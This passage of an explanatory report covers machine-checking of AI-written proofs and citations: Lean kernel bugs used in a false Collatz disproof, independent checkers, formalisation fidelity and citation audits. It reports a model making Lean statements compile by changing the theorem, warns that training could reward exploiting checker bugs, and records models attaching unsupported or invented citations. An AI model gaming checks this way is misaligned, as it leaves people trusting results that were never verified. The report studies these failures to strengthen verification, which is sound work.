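Outside formal proofs, an operator can look for uninformative fields by changing the facts and seeing whether the fields change. If the invoice total rises from €1,280 to €12,800 and the stated reason for approval stays the same, the reason gives the company no information about the amount. The operator can then replace the field with something a program can test, such as the order number and the approved limit, or have a person read it. Keeping an untested field may be worse than leaving it out, because a reader may assume it was checked.

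### How Lean accepted a disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof, produced with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it.

The disproof was wrong. Lean's kernel, which checks every step of a proof, had a bug. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator, reports that the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. This made it possible to prove a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so someone could have used the bug to "prove" anything.

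Kiran Gopinathan found the cause on 28 July, reduced it to a short example and reported it. Lean's developers proposed a fix an hour later. Lean (2026) published the corrected version with a notice, dated the same day, warning that the bug also affected comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from authors who might be dishonest.

An author was unlikely to trigger the bug by accident. Lean normally checks definitions before they reach the kernel, and that check would have caught the faulty one, but the disproof used code that sent it directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting such code. De Moura rejected the idea because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files by hand, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions itself.

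The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but it had an unrelated one, and the disproof exploited both. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix came out about a week before the kernel bug was reported, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

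This was one of several faults that people used AI to find that year. In early 2026 they found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. Three days before Kumar published the disproof, Lean (2026) fixed a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched Lean's kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found more mistakes. A security notice published by Openwall (2026) quotes de Moura as saying of the Collatz case that this "is going to keep happening."

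Faults outside the kernel can mislead people too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a few lines of nonsense as a checked proof because of a fault in a function that extracts part of a text. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified version of zlib exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The proof about zlib didn't cover that code.

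### How much do extra checkers help?

Lawrence Paulson, the computer scientist who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers are much use. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he compared storing complete proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere and then finding that it doesn't start either. Writing two days after the Collatz bug was reported, he said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

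Evidence against this came within days. De Moura reported that nanoda caught every mistake Selsam found. Those were deliberate tests, so they show that a second checker can stop a false proof somebody wanted to publish, but not that one has done so. Lean's August release notes (2026) list six actual or possible soundness bugs, two of which would have affected people who used comparator without an external checker such as nanoda.

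Independent checkers can also share a mistake. A later Lean release fixed another kernel bug, and nanoda had accepted a false proof that relied on it too. The developers believed that a third checker, lean4lean, was unaffected. Lean4lean did have the Collatz bug, because its author had adapted that part from the official kernel, but nanoda didn't. Running up-to-date copies of both checkers would therefore probably have caught both false proofs, though neither checker would have caught both alone.

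Paulson would rather make the kernel smaller. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated definitions, and he had heard that these caused the Collatz bug. Isabelle and the related HOL systems derive such definitions from a few simple rules, so a mistake in the derivation can't produce a contradiction. That is a strong argument for small kernels, though Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. Switching would also be a lot of work for people with millions of lines of Lean.

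Lean's developers have instead added more kernels and begun to prove them correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Lean came with four additional kernels and a command that rechecks a proof with all of them. Claude, closely supervised by Joachim Breitner, wrote one of these kernels, con-leche, and a proof that it can never accept a contradiction. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, which assumes that standard set theory is consistent. Con-leche can check the 2.5 million lines of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds.

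A verified kernel can still fail if its compiler or runtime has a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same checking method. The two versions run on different compilers and runtimes, which are unlikely to share a bug. This is much better protection than Lean had in July. But some Lean projects now exceed 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of more than a billion. De Moura warns that the present method of running extra kernels won't scale to that size.

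### Fixing a fault once for everyone

Supporters of formal proof can reply that a checker is one fairly small program that everybody shares. When somebody finds a fault, its developers can fix it for all users, and anyone can recheck old proofs with the corrected version. The Collatz case supports this reply. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour of the report, and nobody had to reconsider what any theorem meant. The developers also added the exploit to a public set of tests for Lean kernels, so other checkers can be tested for the same mistake.

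Fixing a bug in a checker helps only those who install the fix, as the old copy of nanoda showed. The fix also comes too late if a bank has already made a payment, or if a training run has already rewarded a model thousands of times for exploiting the bug. For a published theorem, a few days' delay does little harm. An operator who lets an AI system act as soon as its proof passes should first run several up-to-date checkers on the proof, in a separate process that the system cannot alter.

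Weak specifications have no such shared remedy. Correcting the cowbell problem doesn't correct the next weak specification, so somebody has to judge each one against its purpose. Extra checkers don't help either. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) ran six kernel checks on a deliberately misleading version of a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and all six accepted it. For the same reason, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, advises readers to run some tests of their own on AI-written Lean code before relying on it.

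## Should proofs written by AI have to be machine-checked?

Mathematics is probably the easiest field in which to require machine-checkable output. Mathematicians can state a theorem exactly, they already have proof assistants such as Lean, and AI has made formal proofs much easier to write. But people still have to check that the formal statement is the intended theorem. If a rule required only Lean code, some papers would satisfy it even though no program had checked their main theorem.

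### The case for demanding formal proofs

The mathematician Emily Riehl has argued that her colleagues should demand formal proofs from AI. AI systems can write wrong proofs that look right, and write them faster than people can read them. Scientific American reports that journal editors receive more AI-written proofs than they can vet. If an author must supply a formal proof, the referee no longer has to search a long text for a mistake.

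In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026), a forensic psychiatrist, describes sending a journal a sixty-page proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. In a magic square, every row, column and diagonal has the same total. The reviewer advised Fukui to formalise the proof in Lean with the help of AI agents. The reviewer hadn't looked for an error, because attempts on this problem nearly always contain one that is hard to find.

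Fukui had never written any Lean, but spent the following months translating the argument into it. Lean accepted much of the argument, but one step failed. The manuscript had shown that a certain polynomial was not the square of another polynomial, and had wrongly inferred that the polynomial's values could never be square numbers. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number. The reviewer had been right to doubt the proof, and Fukui found the gap without taking up a referee's time.

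A proof can be too long for referees to check fully. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. The proof had about 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees reportedly said they were "99% certain" it was correct but could not check all the computations. Hales started a project to formalise the proof, which finished in 2014.

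*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts the labour at about 20 work-years. Autoformalisation, in which AI translates ordinary mathematics into a formal language, has since become practical. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results.

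Formal proof can also help AI find new results. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an agent writing Lean proofs resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars each.

Hales values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability, and he addresses a worry that mathematicians may have about Lean's logic. Most of them learned to base mathematics on set theory, while Lean uses type theory, in which every expression has a declared kind. Both were designed to exclude paradoxes such as the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner showing that standard set theory can be translated into this kind of type theory, and that a version of the type theory can be translated back if set theory has some extra axioms. Mathematicians who trust set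 theory therefore have little new reason to doubt Lean's logic. Bugs in Lean's software are a separate risk, as the kernel bug of July 2026 showed.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers written by an internal AI model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three papers the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on.

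Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, reviewed the release on his blog Xena. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, and the three withdrawn papers were not among them. This is weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are more reliable, since a single sign error caused all three withdrawals. But Lean catches this kind of mistake when somebody formalises the argument.

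Buzzard also found that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code didn't include a statement of the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive result that doesn't prove the full conjecture. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard had the impression that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete.

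If a journal required only that AI-written papers include Lean code that compiles, those 38 results could meet the requirement. A reader who saw the label "checked in Lean" would trust a theorem that Lean had not checked.

### Buzzard's four tests

Buzzard proposes four questions to ask before relying on AI-written Lean code. The first is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c, and its claim is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's example of a faulty Lean version amounts to this:

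```
∀ a b c : ℕ, ∀ n ≥ 3, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The Lean statement compiles and looks right, but it is false. The symbol ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement should include the condition that a, b and c are positive.

This mistake would come to light as soon as somebody tried to prove the statement, because no valid proof of it exists. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the author remembers that the numbers must be positive but puts n in the wrong place:

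```
∀ a b c : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → c > 0 →
  ∃ n ≥ 3, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The symbol ∃ means "there is", so this version requires only one suitable n for each choice of a, b and c. The proof takes two lines. If a³ + b³ does not equal c³, then n = 3 works. If they are equal, c is larger than both a and b, so a⁴ + b⁴ is less than c·a³ + c·b³, which equals c⁴, and n = 4 works. Lean would accept a proof like this, and someone would have to read the statement to notice that it isn't Fermat's Last Theorem.

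Reading a statement can take a lot of work when Mathlib, Lean's main library, lacks the necessary definitions. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on definitions in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. That makes sense, because a wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list, which would make the theorem false.

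Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and his computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

The third is whether the code proves the statement that people have read. In a large library, other code can change what a familiar name or symbol refers to. Someone therefore writes the statement in a short separate file that relies only on Mathlib, and the comparator tool checks it against the theorem in the library. According to the tool's description on Ecosyste.ms, a theorem passes only if it proves the same statement, uses no axioms beyond a permitted list, and is accepted by Lean's kernel.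 The user must not compile the author's code beforehand, because the code could alter the file containing the statement.

The last question is whether the proof is valid. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* warns that a project can compile even though its central theorem depends indirectly on "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Comparator should reject such a proof, because "sorry" should not be on its list of permitted axioms. The Collatz case is a reason to run several checkers here too.

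Buzzard had no reason to think that OpenAI's Lean proofs would fail these tests. But more than a month after the release, nobody had applied all four tests to many of the proofs.

### Seventeen million lines in a day

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper. The next day, eight days after Buzzard published his four criteria, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof met them all.

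The first test was easy because experts had already written and vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeta function is zero only at the negative even numbers and at points with real part ½. The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has an arbitrary value at 1. Fukui recounts that if that value had been 0, an early version of the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to the real problem. Two mathematicians proved that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point 1 anyway.

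The checks needed powerful machines but little time, whereas Hales's referees had spent years on a far shorter proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the independent checker nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and the verified kernel con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. Repeating the full comparison requires about 100 gigabytes of memory, which is more than a laptop has but which a university can easily provide.

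Sutherland's records also show how a strict rule could reject a correct proof. The version of con-leche that came with Lean could not process the proof because it didn't support one kind of definition, but a newer version accepted it. Another checker, lean4lean, stopped on five of the 175,187 files because they exceeded its default limit on computation, but passed them when Sutherland raised the limit. A journal that requires a machine check should therefore distinguish between a checker that finds a mistake and one that cannot finish.

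### How often the formal statement is faithful

Most new theorems have no formal statement that experts have already vetted, so an AI system often has to write the statement as well as the proof. The main concern then becomes statement fidelity, which is whether the formal statement means the same thing as the original. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having AI systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean, without proving them.

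The researchers counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two language models each gave it at least 9 out of 10. This rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 randomly chosen cases. Of the statements produced by an agent based on GPT-5.2, 87.2% compiled, but only 57.7% passed the rule. People examined all 67 statements that compiled but failed the rule and found that 54 were wrong and 13 were faithful, so the agent's true success rate was probably a little over 60%.

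One theorem in the test is that a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under multiplication and inverses. The agent's formal version looked almost identical but was false, because Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the formal statement, but it doesn't contain the identity.

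Lean's error messages helped GPT-5.2 write more faithful statements, but also led to many of the wrong ones. With no tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 statements that compiled, of which 45 were judged faithful. When it could see Lean's error messages and try again, 203 compiled and 127 were judged faithful. The number that compiled with the wrong meaning rose from 9 to 76. Some of GPT-5.2's repairs made the statement compile by changing the theorem.

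Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote statements that compiled about 95% of the time, and one of the original judges accepted 83% from each. That understates their performance, because when two AI models reviewed the 54 rejected statements, they found real errors in only four. However, one of the reviewers was Opus 5.5 itself, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training.

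Zhang and colleagues explain why a judge's rejections become less informative as models improve. Let e be the share of compiling statements that are wrong, m the share of wrong statements that the judge accepts, and f the share of faithful statements that it rejects. The share of rejected statements that are really wrong is:

> e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

Suppose an AI judge accepts 10% of wrong statements and rejects 10% of faithful ones. If 30% of a system's statements are wrong, 79% of the judge's rejections are correct. If only 1% are wrong, 8% are correct. In the second case, a journal that automatically rejected papers on the judge's verdict would mostly be turning away faithful statements. It would do better to use the judge to pick out statements for a person to read.

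Research papers are harder to formalise than textbook exercises because their definitions and results depend on each other. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that formalised 20 whole papers and checked the meaning of each statement as it went. Experts found that 473 of 494 items were faithful to the original papers, which leaves about one unfaithful item per paper. If an unfaithful item is the main theorem or a definition used in it, Lean has checked the wrong result. If it is an intermediate step, the main theorem is still proved, so a human checker can concentrate on the main theorem and its definitions.

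### Is a proof nobody has read enough?

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to trust a theorem through a social process. Mathematicians read the proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it in other work. The three argued that formal derivations could not replace this process, and that formal verification of programs would therefore never do for software what proofs do for mathematics.

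*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) applies their argument to AI. It compares Lean-verified proofs to long, boring calculations, and its authors don't want to outlaw either. But they argue that a machine-generated proof becomes mathematics only after other mathematicians have criticized it, its "mechanical bloat" has been removed, and it has become part of what people understand.

The social process has a mixed record of finding errors. Fukui describes how the referees' questions exposed a gap in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, which Wiles and Richard Taylor then repaired. But that proof got unusually careful readers because it was the most important result in decades. Vladimir Voevodsky, another leading mathematician, discovered years after publication that a key lemma in one of his papers was wrong. He concluded that nobody checks a trusted author's hard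 technical arguments in detail, and he spent his last years working on foundations for machine-checked mathematics. An AI system can produce thousands of such arguments without a comparable reputation to support them.

The social process is much better at producing understanding, which machine checking doesn't supply. When Alpöge released his proof, he wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding it. Fukui uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why it is true. Nobody can apply a proof's method to the next problem until someone understands it.

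So far, the machine check has not discouraged people from trying to understand the proof. By 25 November someone had rewritten it in about 113,000 lines, roughly 1/150 of its original length. Other mathematicians wrote a 265-page guide to part of the argument, and another group proposed a public collaboration to write a readable proof. All of them could start from a theorem they knew to be true, without first spending months looking for a fatal mistake.

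DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis's argument is therefore a good reason to require more than a machine check, but not to accept AI-written proofs without one. A stronger practical worry is that requiring machine checks would produce huge amounts of formal mathematics that nobody can use. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) notes that AI agents' formal proofs are already too large for any one person to read and check in full. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support large-scale formalization but warn that rushing it could do lasting damage. A journal can avoid adding to the problem by requiring a successful check before considering a paper, and judging separately whether the result is worth publishing.

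### When the Lean proof differs from the paper

A paper and its Lean code can contain different proofs of the same theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrated this with a simple example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. They gave ChatGPT a proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof used an incorrect factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. ChatGPT's Lean code used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead. Lean accepted the code, although the prose proof was still wrong.

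They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The company announced in September 2026 that solutions can become infinite in finite time if a suitable force acts on the fluid, and published both a paper and a Lean proof. At one point the argument solves an equation Nφ = F and has to limit how sharply the solution, written N⁻¹F, can vary. The two versions are:

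> Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
>
> Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖F‖ₘ is the largest size reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order m, and Cₘ and Kₘ are constants. The Lean version is weaker because it needs five more derivatives of F than it controls in the solution, while the paper's version needs four. The Lean proof also uses a different infinite series.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the paper still needs ordinary peer review. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong. The mismatch doesn't count against the theorem, because the Lean proof derives it from the weaker estimate. But anyone who uses the paper's four-derivative estimate in another proof relies on something this part of the Lean code doesn't establish.

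They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. No program can do that in every case, so no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. People can still check one translation of one paper, and software can make that easier.

*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that links each assumption in a Lean theorem to the matching passage in the paper being formalized, so the paper's author can confirm them without reading the Lean proof. When the system's developers ran it on one of their own papers, it proved 20 of 29 results and showed that two others were false and could not be fixed, though neither was a main result.

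Checking a written proof means checking each of its steps. If a paper argues from a to b and then from b to c, a Lean proof that a implies c doesn't show that either step is sound. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a written proof into small steps and formalises the suspicious ones. The system uses Lean's result for a step only if the formal statement matches the original closely enough. On 350 competition problems, it correctly located the first error, or confirmed that there was none, in 81% of cases, compared with 72% for the same language model without Lean. This could help a referee, but it is far less certain than Lean's check of a formal proof.

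### What mathematical organisations ask for

The most prominent joint position is the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June 2026. A working group of mathematicians and other scholars wrote it after a conference in the Netherlands. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. Its recommendations are not binding.

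The Declaration urges mathematical organisations to set standards for results obtained by automated techniques. It suggests these might include "requiring human descriptions of central arguments" and "insisting on formal verification when appropriate". It also asks individual mathematicians to disclose their use of AI and to provide formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate", but it doesn't define what is appropriate.

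Existing rules mostly place responsibility on people. According to Fukui, the American Mathematical Society's ethical guidelines make authors primarily responsible for correctness. The Leiden Declaration likewise holds human authors exclusively responsible when they publish results obtained with AI, and notes that many journals and publishers already have guidelines on disclosing AI tools. To award its prize for the Riemann hypothesis, the Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians, so a Lean proof alone is not enough.

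Fukui thinks the Clay rules were suited to a time when nobody could check correctness directly, and proposes a public register of formally stated open problems. Anyone could submit a proof, and a program would check whether it proved the registered statement. This would work well for famous problems, because experts could agree on the statement before anyone had a proof to defend, but it would not help with the many theorems that nobody has stated in advance.

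A journal's requirement also wouldn't cover results released outside journals. OpenAI put its 722 papers in an online code repository, and Alpöge released his proof on the web. Mathematicians can still enforce a standard informally by declining to study or build on an AI-written proof until it has passed a machine check, much as Fukui's reviewer did.

Journals could reasonably read "when appropriate" as depending on whether a human author can vouch for the argument. If an author has worked through a short AI-written proof and can defend every step, the journal can review it like any other. If no author has, the journal should require a Lean proof of the main theorem, a specialist's check of the formal statement, and a written account of the central ideas that identifies any steps where the prose and the Lean proof differ. When the formal statement needs thousands of lines of new definitions,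 as with the Hodge conjecture, checking them may take a specialist longer than refereeing an ordinary paper. Until a specialist has checked them, the journal should describe the formal statement as unreviewed, even if Lean has accepted the proof.

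## Can citations and factual claims be checked by machine?

Most factual claims, unlike theorems in Lean, come with no proof. An AI system can usually only cite a source to support a statement that a drug is safe for children or that a court ruled a certain way.

A program can settle whether a cited source exists and whether it contains the quoted words. Deciding whether those words support the claim takes judgement, which an AI model can often supply, though it makes mistakes. Checking a claim also means asking whether the source is reliable and whether the author left out contrary evidence. Neither a program nor a model can settle those questions, but both can help a person look into them.

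### One claim through five checks

Suppose an assistant writes that court cases involving AI-invented citations fell by 75% during 2026. It cites an ABA Journal article, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), and quotes "only 117 in the fourth quarter". The article is about Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer who keeps a database of court decisions on AI-invented material.

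A program can open a citation's link and check whether the title, author and date match. It can also search the source for any quoted words.

The next check is whether the article supports the claim, and it does not. The article reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth, and a fall from 462 to 117 is 75%. But the fourth-quarter count was incomplete. The words "so far" come just before the quotation, and the article appeared on 23 November, more than five weeks before the quarter ended. A language model given the whole sentence would probably detect this, but one given only the quotation could not.

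Suppose the assistant corrects itself and writes that cases fell by 19% between the first quarter and the third, which the article supports. To judge the article's reliability, a program could confirm that the ABA Journal is on a list of approved publications, but this wouldn't show how complete the database is. Charlotin finds cases through referrals and searches, and the database leaves out every invented citation that no court noticed.

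There is also contrary evidence. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database's total at 712 decisions at the end of December 2025. By November 2026 the total was 2,334, with 1,390 from 2026 and 944 from earlier years. Charlotin has therefore apparently added about 230 older cases since the Bloomberg article, an increase of about a third. The recent quarters may grow in the same way, and a 23% increase would bring the third quarter up to the first quarter's current figure.

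The decline may still be real, and Charlotin attributes most of it to better AI models and tools. But a reader needs both articles to see the problem, and no program can guarantee that it has found every relevant article.

### How systems make citations checkable

Most assistants that cite sources use retrieval-augmented generation. A search program finds relevant passages and gives each one an identifier, and the model writes an identifier after each claim. A program can then reject any identifier that the search program didn't assign, so the model cannot cite a document that the search didn't return. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) contrasts this with writing the answer first and looking for sources afterwards, which makes mismatches between claims and sources more likely.

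A model can still misquote a real passage. To prevent this, the system can copy the quotation from the document instead of letting the model write it. Anthropic's Citations API, for example, returns the exact position of the cited text, so an application can display the original words. In 2022, DeepMind's GopherCite used constrained decoding to make the model's quotations match the source exactly.

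A checker also has to split the answer into single claims. "Aspirin lowers fever and is safe for children" contains a true claim and a false one, and a source might support only the true one. Some systems use a language model to do the splitting. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed program that separates sentences and applies each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. This takes little computation and gives the same result every time, but it doesn't separate two claims within a sentence, and it may apply a citation to earlier sentences that the writer didn't mean it to cover.

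*DeepTRACE* (2025) defines two measures of citation quality. Citation accuracy is the share of an answer's citations whose source supports the statement. Citation thoroughness is based on all the pairs of a statement and a source that supports it, and is the share of those pairs that the answer cites. In the paper's example, four of seven citations are accurate and there are ten supporting pairs, so accuracy is 4/7 and thoroughness is 4/10. An answer with a single, correct citation would have perfect accuracy but very low thoroughness if there were many supporting pairs.

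### How often sources support the claims

In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang audited four generative search engines and found that citations fully supported only about half of the generated sentences. Current systems search far more widely, but the problem remains.

Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models 130 research questions and had each write a report with citations. A program tested whether each link worked. A language model then judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. These are some of the results, in percentages of citations:

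| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| OSS-120B | 83.9 | 68.7 | 24.4 |

GPT-5.4's citations always led to working pages, nearly always on the right topic, but those pages contained the stated facts less than half the time.

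More searching made the models' citations less reliable. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine. Longer searches may also lead a model to make more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

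In biomedical answers, too, many real citations don't fully support the claims they're attached to. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three open-weight models on unsolved research questions. Nearly all the citations from two of them were real, but the third, GLM-5.1, often invented identifiers for clinical trials. Of 4,649 real citations, 37% supported the claim, 47% supported part of it, and 16% pointed to the wrong paper. DeepSeek-V4 produced almost three-quarters of these citations, so the percentages mostly describe that model.

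*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Wu and colleagues tested seven older models on medical questions. Between 50% and 90% of the models' responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. Percentages for whole responses look worse because a response with even one unsupported statement is not fully supported. If each statement has a 70% chance of being supported, and the chances are independent, a response with five statements is fully supported only 17% of the time.

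All of these rates depend on the judge. In *OpenBioRQ*, one AI judge put the share of wrong papers at 15.9% and another at 10.6%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports an evaluation in which citation accuracy was 78% for OpenAI's research agent and 94% for Claude with search, far higher than Onweller and colleagues' figures. The models, questions and judges all differed, so none of these numbers is a general error rate for AI citations.

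*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) found that showing the judge only the opening of a source made the error rate look several times higher, because the support was often further down. The study also tested a filter that sends doubtful citations to a person. Its developers set the filter to catch 90% of bad citations, using passages from elsewhere in the same paper as the bad examples. At that setting, it caught only 37% of harder cases that people had labelled as unsupported. A company that buys such a filter should therefore test it on mistakes from its own documents before relying on the advertised rate.

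### Invented cases in court

People often skip even the simple check that a source exists. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audits 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

Courts have responded more forcefully. The first prominent case was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, in which a New York judge sanctioned lawyers who had cited decisions that AI had made up. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the judge attached one of the invented decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to the opinion as an example, and that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, then copied in its full text. They also added links to the citations inside it, which led to other fake cases, but removed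 the text within days. Until then, a program that searched either database for the case might have concluded that it was real, because this kind of check relies on the database being correct.

Charlotin's database sorts the errors into fabricated cases, false quotations and misrepresented cases, which correspond to the checks for existence, quotation and support. Many people who represent themselves get only a warning, but lawyers have faced fines, struck briefs and referral to their professional body. In April 2026 the Supreme Court of Alabama imposed a penalty of $17,200 on one lawyer. A New York judge ended another case and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Judges have made the same mistake, and a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's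 award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist.

Some courts have changed their rules. In June 2026 the Supreme Court of Florida, in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), replaced differing local orders on disclosing AI use. Anyone who signs a filing now represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", and the court can impose sanctions if that is false. The rule applies whether or not the signer used AI, and it lets the signer decide how to check.

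A court's filing system could do part of that check automatically by looking up every cited case and searching it for the quoted words. Charlotin already offers a program that checks references. Automatic checks would stop most invented cases before a judge had to read them, but they would miss some errors, as a Delaware case shows.

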